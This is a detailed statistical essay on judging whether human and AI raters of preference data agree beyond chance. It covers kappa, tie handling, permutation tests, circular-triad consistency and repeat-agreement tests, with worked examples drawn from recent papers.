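*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) uses kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to show that majority votes can leave out many people's views. On whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. Their own votes counted towards that majority, so they probably disagreed with the other raters even more than the kappas suggest.

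The remedy is to compare each rater only with the other raters. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well AI models follow instructions, has four human judgments for each pair of responses and compares each judgment with the most common choice among the other three. A guesser picking between A and B will match that choice 50% of the time. *DelegationBench* (2026) has three raters and compares each with the other two, but only where those two agree. A guesser would still score 50% on a two-way choice, but skilled raters will score higher than they would on the whole dataset because this method drops many of the harder cases.

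Agreement with a majority isn't comparable with agreement between individuals, even when the rater is left out of the majority. If every rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, two of them agree on 58% of comparisons. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, so a fourth rater agrees with it on 61%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds the same effect in real data, where AI models' agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08 higher on average when they were compared with the human majority instead of individual raters.

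### Ties and extra options

When raters can call a tie, the baseline depends on how the developer scores it. One method counts a tie against a choice of A or B as half an agreement, as Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, do for professional work. Suppose that two guessers each call a tie with probability t and otherwise toss a coin. With probability t², both call a tie and get full credit. In all other cases they get half credit on average, either because exactly one of them called a tie or because their coin tosses match half the time. The baseline is

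t² + (1 − t²)/2 = (1 + t²)/2

Suppose two raters guess at random, choosing each response equally often when they don't vote for a tie. If the developer gives half credit when only one of them votes for a tie, their expected agreement is 52% when a fifth of votes are ties and 62.5% when half are. If the developer gives credit only for exact matches, the 52% falls to 36%. With a fifth of votes being ties, an agreement figure of 50% would therefore be below chance under half credit but well above chance under exact matching.

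People usually agree by chance less often when they have more options, so agreement rates are hard to compare across formats. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five people judged the aesthetics of images. They were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs when they could choose A, B or a tie, but gave identical scores to only 5.7% of single images on a five-level scale. Five people picking options uniformly at random would be unanimous 1.2% of the time in the first format and 0.16% in the second. Each observed rate is about 35 times the corresponding chance rate, so much of the gap between the formats may come from the number of options. For a fairer comparison, the paper also converts the scores into pairwise choices.

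### Comparing the whole pattern of votes

An average can hide how the votes split, so it helps to compare the full pattern with guessing. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for SocialArena, a test of AI models' social intelligence. Three raters each choose A, B, "both good" or "both poor", and the paper compares the results with those of hypothetical raters who guess, picking all four options equally often.

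Real raters did not use the four options equally. They chose A 39.23% of the time and B 43.63%, leaving 17.14% for the other two. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales* warns that uniform guessing can underestimate chance agreement when raters rarely use some options. Randomising the sides determines how guessers split their votes between A and B, but not how often they call a tie, so the developer has to estimate the tie rate from the data.

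The middle column below shows the agreement recalculated for guessers who choose each option as often as the real raters did, with the 17.14% split evenly between the two kinds of tie.

| Votes of three raters | Uniform guessing | Guessing at the observed rates | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6.25% | 14.5% | 39.18% |
| Two the same | 56.25% | 64.3% | 52.54% |
| All different | 37.5% | 21.3% | 8.29% |

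The raters were unanimous more than six times as often as uniform guessers would be, but less than three times as often as guessers with realistic habits. Switching to the realistic baseline lowers kappa from 0.42 to about 0.32. The raters still clearly agree more than guessers would, but the uniform baseline overstates the difference.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is easy to measure, but developers care more about accuracy. The earlier formula for the agreement between two raters, A = a² + (1 − a)², also works in reverse. If their accuracy a is the same on every comparison and their errors are independent, then

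a = ½ + ½√(2A − 1)

Agreement of 63% implies accuracy of about 75%. When chance agreement is 50%, kappa equals (2a − 1)², where a is accuracy, so a kappa of only 0.25 corresponds to the same 75%. *When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues) develops a more general version of this idea, using agreement statistics to estimate how often labels are wrong.

Using the formula to estimate accuracy from agreement requires assuming that raters are right at least half the time and that their errors are independent. Raters who are right 25% of the time agree on about 63% of comparisons, the same as raters who are right 75% of the time, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the two groups. Errors aren't independent when raters rely on the same cue, as Ana and Ben did when both picked the longer answer.

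The formula also fails when some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose everyone gets the easy half of the comparisons right and guesses at random on the hard half. Agreement is then ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. The formula converts this into an accuracy of 85%, but the true accuracy is 75% overall and only 50% on the hard half.

This error always makes the raters look better than they are. On each comparison, agreement exceeds 50% by twice the square of the raters' edge over chance, a − ½. The formula averages these squares and takes the square root, which is never less than the average edge. The two are equal only if the edge is the same on every comparison, which is unlikely. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and describes this as more realistic than spreading the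 errors evenly.

Published figures can be inconsistent with the formula. In *ReFigBench*, human raters agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person had judged, which implies an accuracy of 71%. Even a perfect judge would then match people's choices only 71% of the time, yet the automated judge matched 72.4%. Sampling error could explain the discrepancy, since with so few pairs the 59.1% has a margin of error of about eight points. The 59.1% may also count ties as a third option, in which case the formula does not apply.

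With more raters per comparison, a developer can check whether the data is mixed. Here are two datasets in which five raters have the same average agreement of 75%:

| Split among five raters | Every comparison equally hard, 85% accuracy | Half clear, half coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 45% | 53% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 16% |
| 3–2 | 16% | 31% |

The mixed dataset has twice as many 3–2 splits and far fewer 4–1 splits. This difference can't be seen with only two or three raters per item, because the average agreement then determines how often each split occurs. Statistical models can also estimate each item's difficulty from the votes, an approach *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) prefers to inferring difficulty from agreement.

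*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, uses a simple model of labeling in which raters agree on clear cases and toss a coin on the rest. Under this model, kappa estimates the share of clear cases, at least when both answers are about equally common. In one of the paper's examples, two raters agree on 900 of 1,000 items and kappa is 0.8. About 800 items are therefore clear, and the other 100 agreements are luck, so 11% of the agreed labels are noise.

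In another example, five raters are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items. Kappa is lower, at about 0.64, but only about 3.5% of the unanimous labels are noise, because five coin tosses rarely all match. A dataset with a low kappa can therefore still contain many reliable labels. But using only the unanimous items to test whether the raters beat chance would be circular, because those items were selected for agreement.

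## Running a test against random labels

Even a high kappa can be luck if it comes from few comparisons. A permutation test measures how often random labels would give a result at least as strong as the real one.

### The procedure

A developer can run the test in five steps:

1. Choose one statistic in advance, such as the number of comparisons on which all the raters chose the same response.
2. Calculate it on the hard comparisons, using the list drawn up before labelling.
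3. Randomise the labels in a way that fits the null hypothesis, and calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. Call the number of repetitions m.
5. Count how many of the m random results are at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, report p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

Any filtering that depends on the labels belongs in step 3. A developer who keeps only the three most similar of five labels, as Wang and colleagues did, must filter the random labels the same way.

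Suppose three raters judge the same 40 hard comparisons, with the sides randomised separately for each rater, and all three choose the same response on 17 of them. Raters who toss coins are unanimous a quarter of the time, so we would expect 10. If the developer generates 9,999 sets of coin tosses, about 115 of them will have 17 or more unanimous comparisons, so p is about 1.2% (116/10,000). Sixteen unanimous comparisons would also have been significant at the 5% level, but fifteen would not. Testing average agreement, which is 61.7% here, would give the same p-value, because with three raters average agreement depends only on the number of unanimous comparisons.

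This example is simple enough to solve without simulation, and the binomial formula also gives 1.2%. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) gives a fast exact method for comparing two systems when the statistic is based on a sum of whole numbers over the items. On 10,000 sentences, the method took about a tenth of a second, ten times faster than drawing 20,000 random samples. It also works for coin-tossed labels, because each comparison adds its own whole number of agreements to the total.

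Forty comparisons are enough to detect strong agreement but not weak agreement. Raters who each pick the better response 60% of the time would pass this test only about 7% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) similarly points out that when most comparisons are close calls, careful and careless raters produce similar data, so any method of checking raters' effort needs many labels to tell them apart.

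### Why the formula adds one

The share of random results that match or beat the real one, b/m, is the wrong p-value to report because it can be zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why. If the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset is just one more random dataset, so it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all m + 1. It comes first with probability 1/(m + 1), but b/m is zero when that happens.

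With only 20 repetitions and a 5% threshold, a test that uses b/m as its p-value rejects a true null hypothesis 9.5% of the time. With more repetitions, the error is small for a single test but can still matter across many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 repetitions each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have b/m = 0, and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple testing.

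Papers differ on whether to add the one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) adds it when comparing two systems by randomly reversing the signs of the differences between their scores. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) leaves it out.

### What to randomise

The simplest way to do step 3 is to replace every choice with a coin toss between the two responses. If the software randomised which response appeared on each side separately for each rater, this is the right null hypothesis for raters who ignore the content, including those who click left out of habit.

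If all the raters saw the same response on the left, the developer should generate the random labels by shuffling each rater's clicks across the comparisons that rater judged, instead of tossing coins. The two raters described earlier, who agreed on 82% of comparisons by clicking left without reading, would easily pass a test against coin tosses, which agree about 50% of the time. Their shuffled clicks also agree about 82% of the time, so a test against shuffled clicks shows no agreement beyond chance. Shuffling also preserves how often each rater called a tie, so the developer doesn't have to estimate a tie rate for guessers.

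Fisher's two tea-tasting designs differ in the same way. If the lady knows there are four cups of each kind, she gives four "milk first" answers, as shuffling a rater's labels keeps the number of left clicks fixed. The number can vary if a coin flip decides how each cup is made.

| What the test randomises | What stays the same | What a low p-value is evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Every choice, by coin toss | Which raters judged which comparisons | Raters picking each response half the time, independently |
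| Each rater's left and right clicks, across comparisons | How often each rater clicked left | Raters clicking left at their own steady rate, whatever the responses |
| The raters' names, within each comparison | The votes on each comparison | Raters being interchangeable |

The developer must shuffle the left and right clicks, not the choices between the new model and the old one. Shuffling the model choices would repeat the mistake that produced a kappa of 0 for two good raters.

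Shuffling clicks also assumes that a rater's habits stay the same throughout. If everyone clicks left more often as they tire, and everyone sees the comparisons in the same order, their real clicks will match each other more often than their shuffled ones. Shuffling only within short stretches of the queue prevents this, just as shuffling within groups of similar length can remove the effect of length.

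*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the public HelpSteer3 dataset to test whether a strong preference among some raters predicts another rater's choice. Votes on the same pair of responses are not independent, so the test averages them, then shuffles whole pairs within subject areas 10,000 times. The paper also tried reusing the votes that had formed the overall label. This is circular and produced 100% agreement at every strength of preference except ties, so the paper rightly does not rely on it.

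*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shuffled raters' names to test whether raters have personal styles when they explain their labels. In one dataset, a rater's identity accounted for an average of 3.85% of the variation in features of the explanations, compared with 0.65% after shuffling. The p-value was 0.0002, the lowest that 5,000 shuffles can give. But shuffling names leaves the votes on each comparison unchanged, so it can't show whether raters agree more than guessers would. Prabhakaran and colleagues similarly shuffle raters' demographic profiles to test whether groups of raters differ. They chose a permutation test because standard tests assume that labels are independent.

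### Testing several subsets

A developer may want to test hard comparisons in law, medicine and mathematics separately. If raters guess on ten such subsets, the chance that at least one will pass a 5% test is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The p-value of 1.2% in the earlier example would still be significant with four tests, where the threshold is 1.25%, but not with five, where it is 1%.

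The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and gives each a limit of 5% times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The developer finds the highest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and every one ranked before it. This aims to keep false findings to about 5% of the accepted results, on average. Prabhakaran and colleagues report significance both with this correction and with no correction, because researchers disagree about how strict to be.

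Stricter thresholds need more repetitions. With 999 repetitions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1%, so no result can pass a Bonferroni correction for more than 50 tests at an overall significance level of 5%.

### How strong is the agreement?

The developer should report an interval for the agreement alongside the p-value. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap, which draws 40 comparisons at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the agreement. After this is repeated thousands of times, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the three raters in the example, it runs from about 52% to 72%.

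That interval accounts for variation in the choice of comparisons but not in the choice of raters. To cover both, the developer must also resample the raters, without counting a rater's agreement with a copy of themselves. This does not work well with only three raters, because about one draw in nine will consist of the same person three times. If several comparisons share a prompt, the developer should resample whole prompts, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* does.

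### Circular choices

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published two tests for paired comparisons in 1940. One needs only one judge, who compares every pair in a set of n items. The test is based on circular triads, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three choices among three items can turn out eight ways, and two of those are circular, so a judge who guesses at random produces a circular triad a quarter of the time.

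If T is the number of circular triads, the coefficient of consistence is

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

where T_max, the largest possible number, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. A judge with no circular triads scores 1.

The University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency* includes an example of a dog choosing between six foods. The dog preferred meat to biscuit, biscuit to apple, and apple to meat. Of the 20 triads, 5 were circular and at most 8 could have been, so ζ is 0.375. Guessing would also produce 5 circular triads on average, and the p-value is 0.51, so this ζ is not evidence of even moderate consistency.

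The value of ζ expected from guessing falls as the number of items grows, from 0.375 for six items to 0.25 for ten and 0.09 for thirty. With only four items, a guesser produces no circular triads 37.5% of the time, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that the labels beat chance. With six items, this happens only 2.2% of the time.

Few preference datasets compare every pair of responses to a prompt. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the developer can still estimate ζ from only the triads with all three comparisons, provided the compared pairs were chosen at random. If 40% of comparisons are available, about 6% of triads are complete.

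They also show that a judge can be consistent without being reliable. Someone who invents a random ranking and sticks to it makes no circular choices, but may invent a different ranking tomorrow. In their tests on ranking patients and homeless households by need, Llama made the fewest circular choices of three AI models on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run. Consistency doesn't imply quality either, since Ana could also get a perfect ζ through her habit of picking the longer answer.

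AI judges do better than guessing on this measure. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which concerns long answers to questions, reports circular choices in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Guessing would produce them in at least 25% of cases.

### Agreement among several judges

Kendall and Babington Smith's other test measures agreement between judges. Take every comparison and count the pairs of judges who made the same choice. If the total is Σ, and m judges each made N comparisons, then

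u = 2Σ / (N × m(m − 1)/2) − 1

The denominator is the number of chances to agree, so Σ divided by it is the average agreement. Therefore u is twice the average agreement minus one, the same as the fixed-baseline coefficient calculated for Rosa and Tom. In the example with three raters and 40 comparisons, agreement of 61.7% gives u = 0.23.

With three judges, the lowest possible u is −1/3 rather than −1, because three judges choosing between two options can't all disagree. R Documentation's *Kendall's Coefficient of Agreement* gives the minimum as −1/m for an odd number of judges and −1/(m − 1) for an even number. The value of −1/3 corresponds to the one-third agreement found when a developer keeps only split comparisons.

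In an example from Real Statistics, eight food critics compare five factors in choosing a restaurant. They agree about 62% of the time, so u is 0.24. The significance test converts u into a chi-square statistic, (u(m − 1) + 1) × N, with N degrees of freedom, and gives p = 0.0027. This approximation is poor with few judges, so simulation or an exact table is better in that case. For the three raters in the earlier example, the approximation gives p = 0.029, more than twice the exact figure.

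A high u doesn't imply a high ζ. Judges may agree because they all make the same circular choices (*The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception*, 2020).

### When comparisons depend on each other

Kendall and Babington Smith's procedure assumes that judges make each comparison independently. But a judge who has just preferred A to B and B to C may choose A over C to be consistent, without looking at either again. If comparisons aren't independent, the true rate of false positives can be substantially higher than the test's nominal 5%.

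Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *TASTE* when they tested professional designers' preferences. Five designers compared four AI-generated images for each prompt, two at a time, and the study converted each designer's six choices into a ranking. The majority's choices can contain a circular triad even though no single ranking can. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

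Zhu and colleagues therefore compared the designers with people who rank the images at random. Five such people produce a circular majority for 21.1% of prompts. Treating every choice as a separate coin toss would have given a baseline of 62.5% and made the designers look far more consistent than they were. The designers' rates ranged from 6.2% to 15% across nine criteria, such as typography and colour. Four were significantly below 21.1%, but only two of those would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. Agreement provided much stronger evidence, as it was higher than under random ranking for all nine criteria, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰.

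Factions with different tastes can still produce low rates of circular majorities, although Zhu and colleagues argue that low rates rule such factions out. If three designers share one ranking and the other two share another, the majority always follows the three, so there are no circular majorities. Circular majorities can also arise without guessing, since the ABC, BCA and CAB voters are each consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes the same point about a single AI model, whose circular choices may come from switching between several consistent rankings.

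Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed more sensitive tests for cyclic preferences. They find the scores that best explain how strongly people preferred one item to another, then measure how far the average preferences depart from the differences between those scores. In one simulation with 30 items and two cycles, their test had a power of 82%, compared with 8% for counting circular triads.

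Singh and Davidov's null hypothesis is that there are no cycles, not that the judges are guessing. Judges who guess at random also satisfy it, because their choices fit a model that gives every item the same score. The test is therefore most useful once labels have beaten chance, for checking whether a reward model that gives each response one score can represent them. It was designed mainly for numerical strengths of preference, so it suits ratings on a scale better than choices between A and B.

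### When raters share no comparisons

Agreement between raters can't be measured directly when no two of them judge the same pair. Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, with AI-written replies to three pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. Each claim had 130 replies. Five politics students each judged 170 pairs of replies per claim, choosing which reply was more convincing, which was more emotional and which was more likely to be shared. This gave 45 conditions, one for each combination of student, claim and question.

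To check each student's consistency, Kronfeld and colleagues ranked the replies by that student's wins minus losses and measured how often the student's choices matched the ranking. Between 83% and 89% of each student's choices matched, but by a rough calculation, about 80% would match even if the student had guessed. The expected match is this high because the ranking came from those same choices and each reply appeared in fewer than three comparisons on average. A reply that won its only comparison will rank above most that lost theirs.

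The permutation test allows for this, because it builds a new ranking from each set of shuffled choices. After 1,000 shuffles per condition, 34 of the 45 conditions beat chance at the 5% level. If everyone had been guessing, we would expect about two to do so. The students as a group were clearly not guessing, but in the other 11 conditions the test couldn't distinguish a student's choices from random ones.

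Kronfeld and colleagues measured agreement among the students' rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. W averaged 0.33 and was higher than for shuffled rankings in eight of nine conditions. Five random rankings have an average W of 0.2, not 0, so the agreement was modest. Giving all five students some of the same pairs would have allowed a more direct test.

### Weak signal everywhere, or a few clear comparisons?

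When labels beat chance, the overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the signal is spread thinly over all the comparisons or concentrated in a few. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time on every comparison agree on 58% of them. They would also agree on 58% if 16% of comparisons were so clear that everyone agreed and the rest were coin tosses (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.58).

As in the earlier example of mixed difficulty, two or three votes per comparison can't separate these cases. Five votes help a little, as this table shows alongside the real votes of Zhu and colleagues' designers, who agreed about 58% of the time as well:

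| Split among five raters | All coin tosses | 70% accuracy on every comparison | 16% clear, the rest coin tosses | Designers in *TASTE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6% | 17% | 21% | 17% |
| 4–1 | 31% | 39% | 26% | 36% |
| 3–2 | 63% | 44% | 53% | 47% |

The designers' votes look much more like a weak preference on most comparisons than a clear preference on a few and random votes on the rest. Zhu and colleagues similarly conclude that the designers share a weak order of preference, with individual noise added. Real datasets can also fall between these two extremes, with accuracy varying from one comparison to the next.

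Ten votes per comparison make it much easier to tell uniform accuracy from a mix of clear and unclear comparisons. If accuracy is 70% everywhere, all ten raters agree on only about 3% of comparisons, because someone nearly always makes a mistake. If 16% of comparisons are clear, all ten agree on about 16%. Among 40 comparisons, that is about one unanimous result in the first case and six or seven in the second.

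The developer can test this by repeating the same five steps, but simulating raters who are 70% accurate instead of tossing coins. These raters would agree unanimously on four or more of 40 comparisons only about 3% of the time, so finding that many would suggest that some comparisons are much clearer than others.

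## Checking raters against their own earlier choices

When raters agree with each other only half the time, they may be guessing, or they may hold firm but different views. A developer can tell the difference by showing raters some of the same pairs again and checking whether they repeat their choices.

### The repeat test

For the repeat test, the developer shows each rater a random sample of their hard comparisons again, with the positions of the two responses swapped. Repeat agreement is the share of these pairs on which the rater picks the same response as before. A rater who tosses a coin each time will pick the same response on half the pairs, on average.

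Swapping the sides of the two responses when a comparison is repeated prevents a habit of clicking one side from being mistaken for a preference. A rater who always clicks left would match their earlier choices 100% of the time if the responses stayed in place, but 0% of the time if they were swapped. Since a side habit can only lower repeat agreement when the sides are swapped, 50% is a safe baseline for testing whether raters do better than guessing.

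Weak preferences produce low repeat agreement. By the formula used for agreement between two raters, a rater who picks response A 75% of the time will make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many preference labels reflect real preferences, but they accept that this rater has a real preference and that training on it can be defensible. When repeat agreement is between 60% and 70%, a single label is unreliable, but thousands of such labels can still be useful.

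In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their judgments after three days and chose the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They made the same choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called one response "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called one "slightly better". Random guessing would produce at least 17 matches out of 29 about 23% of the time, so the slight preferences look no better than guesses.

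However, participants could also answer "about the same", and giving that answer the second time counted as a change. In the study's main data, 18% of judgments were ties. People who guessed, but called ties that often, would repeat a choice only 41% of the time, and would repeat at least 17 of 29 choices only about 4% of the time. Whether the slight preferences beat chance therefore depends on the baseline, and 29 comparisons from at most ten people are too few to be sure either way.

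Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. With 20, a rater needs 15 matches to beat chance at the 5% level, and someone whose true repeat agreement is 68% will reach 15 only about a third of the time. Pooling the repeats across raters is a better way to test whether the group is guessing, and individual results are better used only to find extreme cases.

As with agreement between raters, two choices per pair can't distinguish a weak preference on every pair from firm preferences on some pairs and random choices on the others. Showing each pair more often helps. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the patients' details shuffled each time. The 404 people in the analysis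 attended three to five sessions, so they saw each of these comparisons six to ten times.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone guessing at random would do so about 34% of the time if shown the comparison six times, and 38% if shown it ten times. These rates are below 50% because the "usual answer" is whichever one the person gave more often. The participants as a group were clearly not guessing, even though these questions have no agreed right answer. But the analysis left out anyone who failed an attention check or attended fewer than three sessions, so the 404 participants it included were the more diligent of the 1,410 who took part.

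Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured one patient, and less consistent when the details were evenly balanced. They also agreed less with each other on the comparisons where they were less consistent with themselves.

### Reading it alongside agreement between raters

Repeat agreement is most informative in combination with agreement between raters:

| | Raters agree with each other more than chance | Raters agree with each other at chance |
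|---|---|---|
| **Repeat agreement above chance** | A shared judgment, or a shared cue such as length | Stable differences between raters |
| **Repeat agreement at chance** | Probably a fault in the test, or a change of mind | Guessing, or responses too close to separate |

Suppose half the raters always prefer the response that refuses to discuss physically disciplining a pet, and the other half always prefer the list of methods. Raters then agree with their own earlier choices 100% of the time, but two raters agree with each other only about 50% of the time. A developer who discarded these labels as noise would lose a real difference of view. That difference may not be about values, because Ana's habit of picking the longer answer and Ben's of picking the friendlier one would give the same result. To find out what divides the raters, the developer has to look at what each of them consistently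 chooses.

Raters should almost never agree strongly with each other while matching their own earlier choices only at chance. If a rater's two choices on each pair match no more often than chance, those choices can't reliably match anyone else's either. One possible cause of this pattern is that all the raters saw the same response on the left and many of them clicked left regardless of content. They would agree with each other in each round, then reverse their choices when the sides changed. The software might also have recorded "left" and "right" without recording which response was on which side.

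In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar grid for labelling text. They tested it on four tasks, such as deciding whether a message is offensive, using 50 items per task on which earlier raters had disagreed. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled everything twice, two weeks apart. Their labels matched their own earlier ones 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7% of the time, so they disagreed with themselves about three-quarters as often as with each other. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters could therefore come from each rater's own inconsistency.

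Abercrombie and colleagues also asked two researchers to mark the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and found no significant relationship between these judgments and the grid (p = 0.26). This is weak evidence against the grid, because the researchers often disagreed about the categories, with a kappa of only 0.02 on one task. But it does mean that the grid can't be used to diagnose individual comparisons with much confidence.

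### Memory and changes of mind

Raters who remember their earlier answers can repeat them without having a preference. If a rater guesses on every pair but remembers and repeats a share r of the guesses, repeat agreement is

r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

A rater who remembers 20% of their earlier answers and guesses the rest will repeat their choice 60% of the time. One who remembers 36% will repeat it 68% of the time, the same rate as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Because memory can only raise repeat agreement, a high rate after a short gap is weak evidence of a preference, while a chance-level rate is stronger evidence that the rater has none.

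Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings of an item, and using separate sessions where possible. Abercrombie and colleagues found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported repeat agreement. Most of those that gave enough detail to tell had repeated the items within a single session. Two of the 56 tested different gaps, and both found that consistency fell as the gap grew.

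That decline could come from fading memory or from changing opinions. A developer can get some idea of which by repeating pairs after gaps of different lengths. If raters were guessing and then remembering their guesses, repeat agreement should keep falling towards 50% as the gap grows, whereas a stable preference should make it level off above 50%. Showing a pair twice in each of two sessions also helps. A rater who has changed their mind will be consistent within each session but not between them, while a guesser who remembers nothing will be inconsistent even within a session.

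Longer studies also have drawbacks. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that repeating items can make raters careless, distracted or less strict as they tire. Any of these could lower repeat agreement even if the rater's preferences haven't changed.

Some changes of mind may also be improvements. Many of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer of the patients' details in later sessions. They may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

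In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeat score was within one point of the original. This is a loose standard of consistency, since two random scores on that scale would be that close 52% of the time. On a preference scale, a one-point change could also turn a slight preference into a tie.

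### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Many seemed to be non-attitudes, answers people gave to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

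In other cases, people form a preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they may judge a treatment differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues regard them as weak signal because they reflect real considerations but may change with the wording or context.

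They added two more types of rater response: measurement artifacts, where the rater misreads the task or the AI's response, and genuine preferences. They then looked for all four types in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored AI responses out of 100.

In PRISM, they counted two scores from the same rater as inconsistent if the exchanges were very similar and the scores differed by at least 15 points. This applied to 136 of 683 pairs of scores, or 19.9%. But the AI's responses were identical in only 65 of the 136, and a rater has every reason to score different responses differently. Requiring the same AI model as well left 44 cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues classified by hand:

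| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

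The "Hello" scores are hard to explain as a preference about the reply. But the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and did not analyse the consistent repeats. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

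A rater's choices can also stay consistent when their scores change. A rater might give two responses 87 and 60 on Monday, then 54 and 30 on Friday. Both scores fall by at least 30 points, but the rater still prefers the same response.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). But the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater correctly gave a higher score to the prompt that was more harmful by the definitions in the researchers' appendix.

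The three pairs that made the same request in different words are better evidence. Scores within these pairs differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This shows that wording can matter a great deal, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often it does.

### The majority verdicts that flipped

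Removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, the paper's best-known figure. That figure uses yet another definition of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of prompts scored by the same rater. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts.

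They then split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew panels of five, and checked whether most of each panel scored a prompt above 50 for harm. The more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, so using only those raters would tend to push verdicts towards "harmful" whether or not the others were guessing. Verdicts changed on 17 prompts with only the more consistent half and on 11 with only the less consistent half, according to the appendix.

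A high ratio can come from guessing or from carefully distinguishing mild from severe prompts within a theme, so it isn't good evidence of guessing. Most raters' scores varied less within themes than across random prompts, which suggests these raters were responding to the content. The 18.6% figure therefore shows that the choice of raters can change the results, but not that the excluded raters lacked preferences.

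Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise would not solve the problem, because non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment. They also argue that errors that lean in one direction do not average out, even over many labels. This is right in principle, but the lean they found in PluriHarms could also be a real difference in how strict people are.

Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the raters' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with wording and content. Still, someone can pass a check and stop reading later.

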